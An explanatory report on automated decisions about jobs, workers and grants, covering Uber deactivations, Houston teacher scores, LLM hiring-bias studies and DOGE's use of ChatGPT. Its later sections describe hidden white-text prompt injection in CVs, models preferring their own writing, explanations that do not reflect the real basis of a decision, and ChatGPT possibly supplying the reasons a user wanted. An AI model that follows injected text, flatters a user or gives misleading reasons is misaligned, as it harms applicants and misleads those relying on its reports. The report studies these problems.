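In November, Workday pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. The objection is fair, since the plaintiffs have to prove their claim, but it is not evidence that the tools treat older people equally.

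Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. However, Mobley sometimes left his education dates off his CV because employers might use them to work out his age, and Hughes always leaves hers off when she has the choice. Omitting the dates is a sensible precaution for an applicant, but it removes the easiest way to find out later whether a tool disadvantaged older people.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing to keep it confidential. An employer or vendor could then know that a tool fails the four-fifths rule while the people it rejects have no way to find out. The best argument for confidentiality is that without it, companies might not test at all, for fear of creating evidence against themselves. A court could probably reduce this conflict by requiring disclosure of the raw pass rates and keeping the lawyers' analysis private,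 but someone would still have to keep a record of the applicants' ages.

A government investigation could also obtain the figures. But *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing disparate impact rules contradicts the main American law against job discrimination. Applicants may have to rely more on private lawsuits like Mobley's, in which plaintiffs struggle to get the data.

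### Kistler v. Eightfold: a right to see the score

Another lawsuit does not rely on group figures. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and another applicant sued Eightfold AI, whose hiring platform allegedly rates an applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the platform labels people as, for example, a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human reviews the application.

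Kistler's case rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that also covers background checks on job applicants. The law calls these checks consumer reports and gives the people they describe certain rights. If Eightfold's score is a consumer report too, applicants should be told that it exists, be able to see it and have a chance to correct mistakes. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Outten & Golden, says Eightfold offers none of this.

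The plaintiffs only have to show that Eightfold compiled a consumer report without following the required procedures, not that the score is biased. The law allows damages of US$100 to US$1,000 for each wilful violation, according to National Law Review. If a court found one such violation for each of a million applicants, damages would total between US$100 million and US$1 billion, which would give vendors a strong reason to show people their scores.

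Eightfold denies the allegations. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or customers supplied. The *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint* alleges that Eightfold also collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. Much may depend on who is right, because a company that gathers information about a person from elsewhere looks more like a background-check agency than one that only compares her CV with a job advert.

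Seeing the score would help an applicant most when the facts behind it are wrong. If the software misread a job that lasted from 2019 to 2024 as ending in 2019, she could point out that she was not out of work for those five years. Seeing the score would help less if the facts were right and the model gave too much weight to an unbroken career. Applicants who could see their scores could also pool them and compare them by age. The volunteers would not be a representative sample, but they could at least supply the ages missing from the data in Mobley's case.

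## Can software discipline or dismiss workers?

Software can cut off a worker's income as well as reject an applicant. According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's systems blocked European drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without a person judging each case first. Being blocked has a more immediate effect than losing the chance of a job, because the driver loses money that day.

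### From a measurement to a sanction

The usual sequence is short:

1. The employer chooses something to measure, such as items packed per hour, customers' star ratings or pupils' test results.
2. It sets a target or a threshold.
3. Software compares each worker's figure with the threshold and flags those on the wrong side.
4. The worker gets a warning, or the software suspends her account.
5. If the figure stays low or the suspicion remains, the employer dismisses her or closes the account for good.

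Software can discipline or dismiss workers without AI, and even a correct measurement can mislead. Suppose a warehouse expects workers to pack 100 items an hour. One worker packs 100 an hour for seven hours, then spends the eighth waiting for someone to repair her scanner. The software divides 700 items by eight hours, gets 87.5, and warns her for being slow. A manager who saw the broken scanner could cancel the warning if she had the authority and reviewed the case in time.

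Amazon's warehouses are the best-known example. In a letter published by The Verge in 2019, a lawyer for the company told American labour officials that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in little over a year. The company said managers could override the system and that workers received coaching before they were dismissed.

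Both accounts can be true, because managers may have the power to cancel notices but rarely use it. How many notices they cancelled, and why, would be better evidence than the fact that they could cancel them.

### Uber's fraud checks in court

In the best-documented European case, Uber sent four drivers messages saying that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's April 2023 ruling, reports that three of the messages did not specify what the driver had done. The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone.

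Uber said that software had only started the process. A program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the decision. Under the company's protocols, they had to examine other facts besides the software's output. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that both had to agree before Uber closed an account, and that in 2021 the lower court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention".

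The appeal court wanted evidence that the team had done this. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decision, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the driver. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were also no examples or figures for cases in which the team, based in Krakow, had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court as finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

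The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. So the same software and protocols produced three unsupervised decisions and one that was probably supervised.

In an interview, a driver can supply facts that are missing from the file, such as a closed road that forced a detour. But the interviewer may have already made up her mind, and two careful employees could in principle clear or condemn a driver from the file alone. The court did not have to decide whether any of the four drivers had cheated.

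#### What a company has to explain

The three drivers also won the right to an explanation. Uber had refused to give one, arguing that the details were trade secrets and would help fraudsters avoid detection. The court held that these concerns could not justify withholding everything. Metikoš (2023) writes in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that a company must disclose the factors it considered and their overall weights, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. For example, it might tell a driver that repeated detours counted far more than cancelled trips, without revealing how many detours trigger an alert.

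The same day, the court ruled in a case about Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator reports that these drivers wanted to know about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how Ola allocated trips, and were not contesting a dismissal. In 2021 a lower court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

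Metikoš welcomes the rulings but criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Because of that limit, the driver whom Uber had interviewed did not win an explanation of the software. But a person who exercises real judgement can still rely heavily on a score she doesn't understand. Austria's data protection regulator took a broader view in 2020 and granted an explanation of a decision that software had not made alone.

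Two Uber drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, had won the right to an explanation of decisions about them, but in October 2023 a district court found that Uber had still not provided one. Uber had sent them more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already discounted, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were rising by €4,000 a day. The judge thought Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. Uber maintained that human teams had reviewed the cases and that it was protecting trade secrets, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*.

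### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations and for not telling drivers enough about them. The investigation, which began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers, covered temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case.

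Uber's systems suspended drivers when they detected what looked like a needless detour to raise the fare, or a trip the driver had accepted without intending to complete. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that these suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivation. Uber and the authority therefore disagree about whether a person was involved before drivers with low ratings permanently lost their accounts. Uber has appealed. The authority says that Uber has since stopped the practice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), so the case is not evidence of how Uber treats drivers now.

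Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is about €6.5 million per driver, but the 126 covers only one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022, and it leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published the total number of drivers affected. It also based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover rather than on what each driver lost, and the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover.

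Uber points out that drivers can dispute a suspension, but its response to the fine gave no figure for how many succeed. Even a success rate would not show how many suspensions were wrong, because it leaves out drivers who never appealed. If a platform blocks 1,000 drivers, 100 appeal and 60 win, the success rate is 60%, but only 6% of the blocks are known to be wrong. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 900 drivers were wrongly blocked. Drivers who win may also lose income while they wait. A driver who normally earns €150 a day and gets her account back after ten days has lost €1,500 unless the platform compensates her.

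Some drivers dismissed by Uber have also lost work on other platforms. Abdifatah Abdalla, who lost his work with Kapten and Bolt as well, said in ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), "I've lost all my income because of what they did to me." He was one of six drivers who won a separate case against Uber in 2021. Uber did not appear in court to contest it, so the judgment is weak evidence for the union's claim that an algorithm had dismissed them.

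Software can also reduce a driver's income without closing her account. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a collective claim against Uber, alleges that Uber's automated system unlawfully sets drivers' pay and decides who gets which trips. Economists working for the claimants estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch sample now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year, though the estimate is preliminary. A driver who gets worse trips receives no notice of the change and has no decision to appeal against.

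### Houston's secret teacher scores

The Houston school district in Texas used a more complicated calculation to judge its teachers between 2011 and 2015. The Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) is a statistical model from SAS, the company that now sells risk scores to Nevada's food assistance programme. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains the outline:

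1. The model estimates how much a teacher's pupils improved in standardised tests, compared with the state average for the same grade or course.
2. It divides that difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate could be off by chance.
3. The result is an index, which the district sorted into five ratings. A teacher between −1 and 1 showed "no detectable difference" from average, and one below −2 was "well below" it.

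Suppose two teachers' pupils both improve by 3 points less than average. If the standard error for the first teacher is 2, her index is −1.5 and she is rated "below". If it is 1.4 for the second, perhaps because she has more pupils, her index is about −2.1 and she is rated "well below". The second teacher gets a lower rating because the estimate for her is more precise, even though her pupils did no worse.

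Chance alone will also put some teachers in the bottom group. If the errors are normally distributed, an exactly average teacher has about a 2.3% chance of an index below −2. In a district with 3,000 such teachers, about 68 would get the lowest rating each year.

#### How the score became a reason to leave

In 2012 Houston's school district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It used the scores to rate teachers as ineffective, aimed to keep no more than 15% of those teachers, and judged principals partly on whether the district met this goal. In each school year from 2011–12 to 2013–14, between 20% and 25% of these teachers left. Most kept their jobs, so a low score did not automatically lead to dismissal.

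The district said it never dismissed a teacher for a low score alone. But four teachers received letters saying the school board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for their pupils' lack of progress or low value-added scores. The union counted twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to end for this reason. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to another post before any formal proceedings.

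Until 2014, the score counted for half of a teacher's appraisal, and classroom performance was supposed to be rated separately. The teachers alleged that supervisors had to change their classroom ratings to match the score, which the district denied. If the teachers were right, the classroom ratings were not an independent check on a bad score.

#### Why nobody could check it

A Texas teacher facing dismissal could have a representative, hear the evidence and cross-examine witnesses. But no witness from the district could show that her score was right. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

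The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could alter every other teacher's score.

Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith reasoned that teachers too must be able to test the evidence against them. SAS could keep its secrets, but then the district would have to stop using the scores for such serious decisions.

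The judge's ruling of May 2017 let the due process claim go to trial but was not a final judgment against the district. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were irrational. Their own expert had agreed that a teacher's score was correlated with her effect on test results. Dismissing a teacher over a score she can't check can therefore be unfair even if the scores are informative about teachers in general.

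The two sides settled that October. Houston agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge, and to pay US$237,000 in legal fees, according to Education Week (2017). The district had already stopped using EVAAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. One plaintiff, Daniel Santos, had won awards for his teaching, yet EVAAS rated him ineffective. The awards don't prove the score was wrong, but he had no way to check it.

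### Explanation, hearing and speed

| Workers | Could anyone explain the result? | Did the worker have a hearing first? | When did income stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Uber drivers accused of fraud | Uber could, but refused | No | When Uber blocked the account |
| The driver Uber interviewed | Uber described the conduct, but not the software's logic | Yes | When Uber closed the account |
| Houston teachers | Not the district, and SAS kept the method secret | They had a right to one, but some left first | Normally after the formal process |
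| Amazon warehouse workers | Yes, as a rate measured against a target | Amazon says it coached them first | On dismissal, after warnings |

The Houston teachers could question witnesses at their hearings, but this did little for them because they could not challenge their scores without an explanation of them. An explanation alone would have done little for the Uber drivers. If Uber had told a driver that it had blocked her for detours, she would still have needed to reach someone who could check the road closures and restore her account.

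The teachers had time to challenge the decision while they were still employed, partly because the American Constitution protects a public employee's interest in a job that the state can end only for good cause. But a platform driver can lose her income before she knows there is a case against her. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since drawn up rules aimed at automated dismissal.

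Immediate suspension is sometimes reasonable. If a passenger reports an assault, the platform should block the driver before it investigates, because waiting could put someone else in danger. A suspected detour may cost a passenger a few euros, which the platform can refund, so the platform could let the driver keep working while it asks her why she took that route.

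## What changes when a language model makes the judgement?

Uber's software could measure a detour, but it couldn't read a driver's message saying that the police had closed the road. A language model can read such a message and take account of facts that the form has no field for.

### How an instruction becomes a verdict

A language model produces its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next word is, given all the text so far, and selects one. To get a decision out of it, an organisation does the following:

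1. It writes an instruction, such as "decide whether to interview this candidate".
2. It adds the job advert or the benefit rules, and then the person's documents.
3. It sends all of this to the model as a single text.
4. An ordinary program looks for a "yes", a "no" or a score in the reply and acts on it.

An employer that sets a knock-out question chooses the condition, and anyone who sees the question can predict the result. If the employer instead asks a language model for "suitable" candidates without defining the word, the model's training determines what counts as suitable. Some of the discretion that fixed rules gave to an agency's own designers therefore passes to the company that trained the model, and the results can change when that company releases a new version.

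### The same CV under another name

Researchers usually test for bias by changing only the name on a CV. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. In each pair, one candidate had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview.

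GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models clearly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, although two of those gaps could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

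The average gap understates how often a name changes an individual's result. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). The Black candidate did better in about 2,180 of these and the White candidate in about 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average. The researchers had set the models to always choose the most likely word, so the names almost certainly caused them. An audit that compares only group pass rates, as the four-fifths rule does, would miss most of these differences.

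Some of the effect may have little to do with race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with and without names, and one model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the CV included a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White person.

A model can also pass a simple test and then fail under realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, instructed models not to discriminate and found little bias when the models saw only a basic task and a CV. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

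The models were still biased when names were removed. They favoured anonymous CVs that mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those that mentioned one at Georgetown or Emory. This supports Derek Mobley's point that software can respond to race through an applicant's college, but here the bias helped applicants from Black colleges, and the experiment did not test Workday's tools.

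The wording of a job advert can also affect a model's responses. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in adverts. For adverts with subtly exclusionary language, the scores varied far more by the job seeker's race than by gender, and were lowest for Black job seekers. This measures how models portray applicants, not how they screen them.

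Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to remove bias may explain the reversal since 2023. If so, the developers overcorrected, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. The tests included no model released after April 2026, and the researchers switched off the reasoning that newer models can do before answering. An employer therefore can't infer from these tests whether its own system favours a group, or which one. It would have to test the model with its own instruction and adverts, and repeat the test after each update.

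Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable remedy than instructions. They located the patterns in a model's internal calculations that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model was running. The gap usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. But this method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which an employer renting a commercial model normally doesn't have.

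### CVs in the model's own style

Many applicants now write their CVs with the same kind of software that employers use to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written CVs from before such tools became common and had several models produce their own versions. When the models compared versions of the same CV, most strongly preferred their own to the human one. Adjusted for writing quality, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models.

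Preferences between CVs written by different models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred CVs it had written to those by Llama 3.3 and mildly preferred them to those by GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did not consistently prefer its own to other models'.

The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their CVs with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. If 10 in every 100 applicants with human-written CVs were shortlisted, 12 to 16 in every 100 who used the employer's model would be. Accountants and salespeople who wrote their own CVs were at the greatest disadvantage.

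Telling the model to ignore where a CV came from, or having it vote alongside smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. Both methods cost the employer little, but the employer has to know about the bias first.

A language model also gives applicants a way to cheat, because it receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one text. An applicant could type "recommend this candidate" in white letters on a white page, which the software will read but a recruiter won't see. A well-designed tool may catch this, but a fixed rule doesn't have the weakness because it never treats an applicant's words as a command.

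### Errors across a million decisions

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time, or when someone words it slightly differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. 18 models answered each question six times, and the paper used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row.

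| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

These figures don't measure how often models misjudge CVs or case files, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The best models did better on text alone.

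GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. If its mistakes were random, it would get all 16 answers to a question right only about 70% of the time, and it does much better than that. Giving it four chances at a question instead of one raises its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%. If an agency handled appeals by running the same model again, the model would probably repeat most of its errors.

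Suppose an agency uses a model to decide a million people's benefits every month, and 2% of the decisions, or 20,000, are wrong. If the errors are random, about 215,000 people get at least one wrong decision over a year, and most of them get just one. If the model always misreads the same kind of file, such as payslips with an unusual layout, the same 20,000 people get the wrong amount every month. The second pattern harms fewer people but harms each of them far more. It is also easier to correct, provided someone notices what those people have in common.

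An agency with a million cases will be tempted to save money with a smaller model or less reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of question groups it got completely right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on arithmetic and rule-following tasks. A pilot with the expensive setting would therefore be a poor guide to a rollout with the cheap one, much as HMRC's pilot of its travel checks was to their rollout.

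In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed the detail that made the question different and either solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. If a model processes case files in the same way, it could miss the circumstance that makes a case unusual, even when the claimant wrote in to explain it.

### Reasons that don't explain the decision

A language model will give a fluent reason for any decision, but that reason may not be what produced it. Karvonen and Marks had models write out their reasoning before deciding on a candidate. The reasoning sounded neutral even when the decisions overall depended on race or gender. A recruiter reading one explanation would have found nothing wrong, because the bias was visible only when the researchers compared many decisions.

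A language model generates its explanation word by word, just as it generates its verdict. If the organisation asks for the verdict first, the explanation that follows can't have led to that verdict, though some models generate hidden reasoning before they reply. Asking for the reasoning first helps, but the verdict may still not follow from it. Kelly and colleagues looked at 132 cases, mostly involving the smallest models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

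Using a language model makes it harder to give people the kind of explanation that the Amsterdam court required from Uber. Uber could look up the factors in its fraud rules and how much each one counted. A company that uses a language model has no such list. If it forwards the model's own explanation to a driver, she may spend her appeal arguing against a reason that had no effect on the decision.

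Changing one fact and running the case again is a better check. If an applicant suspects that a career break counted against her, the employer can remove the break from her CV and see whether the answer changes. It should do this several times, since the answer may also vary by chance. This check doesn't work with a human manager, who will remember the first CV.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

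In April 2025 the American government cancelled more than 1,400 grants for research and other projects in the humanities, worth over US$100 million, after staff had used ChatGPT to help select them. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities, and the staff worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit President Trump set up to cut spending. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), the judge's opinion in a case brought by scholars and writers, describes how the staff chose the grants.

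The endowment's staff first rated each grant by its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects that the president wanted to stop funding. Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that they had rated as unconnected. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and add a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

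ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes, a project to recover ancient Jewish writings from damaged manuscripts, and a project to digitise old books with movable flaps. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", a search that would probably have missed the plastics project.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, but the wording of the question is enough to explain the answers, since almost any study of human culture relates "at all" to some group of people. Agencies can also cancel grants en masse without a language model. *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California research grants* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that federal agencies used keywords to select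 over a thousand grants at the University of California for termination.

#### Who made the decision?

The cancellation letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, who did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He noticed that some of the reasons on the list made no sense and asked Fox to let those projects continue, but added that it was "your decision". Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused. McMahon found that DOGE had made the final decisions and had no legal authority to do so.

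The two men had the power to change the result but had not properly examined the projects, because they had read only the short descriptions and never the applications. McDonald questioned the reasons but did not have that power. The decisions on the grants that ChatGPT flagged were therefore close to unsupervised. However, ChatGPT may not have affected the outcome much. DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, so many of the others would probably have been cancelled regardless of ChatGPT's output.

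The scholars lost income as well as research. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian with a US$60,000 grant, says its terms barred him from teaching and left him without other earnings. The letter that McMahon reproduces cites a new direction for the agency's funding and gives no reason specific to the project. The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. ChatGPT's role became known only after the judge ordered fuller disclosure.

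On 7 May 2026 McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and blocked them, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). She based the ruling on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority, so it is not a general ban on using language models for such decisions. An appeals court is considering the case, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

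### Veterans' contracts

DOGE also used a language model to look for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, finished the first version on his second day in the job. The code gave the model about the first 2,500 words of each contract and flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", the label for those that were for inessential services.

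The model valued over a thousand contracts at US$34 million each, although some were worth as little as US$35,000. One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. According to emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE’s AI Cut Support for Veterans Care*, the model entered "not found" in every field for that contract, treated the work as administrative and marked it for cancellation anyway. A fixed rule could have sent any contract with missing information to a person.

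Lavingia used old, cheap models, and a newer one would probably have misread fewer prices. But it still wouldn't have received every page, and the instructions didn't cover which contracts the law required or how the department worked.

Lavingia and the department both say that staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any, and Lavingia says staff corrected the errors in contract value. The department had cancelled nearly 600 contracts when ProPublica reported in June 2025, so staff had either rejected or not yet acted on most of the 2,000 contracts flagged as "munchable". ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that had been cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The quality of the review is hard to judge, because employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Two senators later asked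 the department's inspector general to investigate.

### Where a model could improve on a rule

A language model could help most when a rule treats people wrongly because the rule doesn't take account of what they write. The model could pick up that an applicant who won't move house is happy to commute, or that the husband who lifts an aged care applicant out of bed is about to have surgery. Language models also have some skill at sorting CVs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several with a model built for hiring and rated their performance as decent.

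The experiments with changed names and rewritten CVs measure whether a detail that should be irrelevant changes a language model's verdict, and no employer hired anyone as a result. They therefore can't show whether a model picks better employees than a knock-out question does. To find out, an employer could interview a random sample of the applicants its model rejected alongside those it accepted, without telling the interviewers which were which.

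An agency could get some of the benefit at much lower risk by letting the model flag refusals for an official to review, but never refuse a claim itself. Suppose a fixed rule refuses 10,000 claims. The model reads the letters that came with them and flags 500 that mention something the rule doesn't cover. At half an hour each, an official would need 250 hours to review them. If the model flags a letter for no good reason, the agency loses half an hour. If it misses one that matters, the claimant is no worse off than under the rule alone, as long as she can still appeal and the official who hears the appeal doesn't treat the lack of a flag as a sign that the refusal was right.

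## Are automated decisions riskier than human ones?

Officials also refuse valid claims, and managers turn away good applicants, so a list of software failures can't by itself show that software is riskier. But software could make fewer mistakes than people and still do more harm if its mistakes keep affecting the same people, last longer and are harder to undo. Replacing officials with software may also remove people who would have refused to apply a bad rule.

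### One mistake at ten employers

Suppose a suitable applicant applies to ten employers, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same screening software, the chance is 30%, because the software makes the same decision each time. If they use three different models that err independently, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

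*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers choose. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether the employers share one ranking or each have their own. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one employer becomes the first choice of the next. A shared error therefore changes who is left out, but not how many. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect in one algorithm than in many, and that correcting a shared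 algorithm helps every applicant at once.

This is a good answer to the fear that shared software will create mass unemployment, but it offers less to a person the software misjudges. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to change its rankings as people gain experience and credentials, but if the software can't interpret an applicant's foreign degree, another year of work won't fix that.

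The objection also doesn't apply to most benefits, because the law grants them to everyone who qualifies. If software wrongly refuses 1,000 families, the money doesn't go to other families instead. Australian home care is more like the job market, because its budget is limited and assigning one person a lower funding level can free money for someone else's care.

Comparing software with the figure of 6 in a million is also unfair because managers' errors aren't independent either. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to underrate people with a foreign accent. Even without software, if an accent raises the chance of a wrongful rejection at each employer from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of ten wrongful rejections rises to about 0.6%, a thousand times higher.

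#### What happened to three million applicants

The best evidence on repeated rejection comes from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The company reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so the results of one bad session were used for every client the applicant applied to in that period.

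*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 3.4 million applicants from 2018 to 2022. The hiring models recommended against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

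If the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate, about 3% of people facing four decisions would have been rejected every time, and about 0.02% of people facing ten would have been. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates varied by position, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce when they used each position's own rate.

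Some of the 4% may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs, but the records contain no separate measure of applicants' quality. To see whether these people had any chance elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. Applicants can't apply everywhere, though. When the researchers limited each person to positions that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

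Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed the CVs to be equally appealing. Employers therefore had few differences in quality to agree about, whereas real applicants differ a great deal.

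#### Different vendors, similar models

Employers may make the same mistakes even if they buy their systems from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that the more accurate language models are, the more their mistakes coincide, even when the models have different developers and designs. Shared training data may be part of the reason. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often, although adapting one general model to several tasks had mixed effects.

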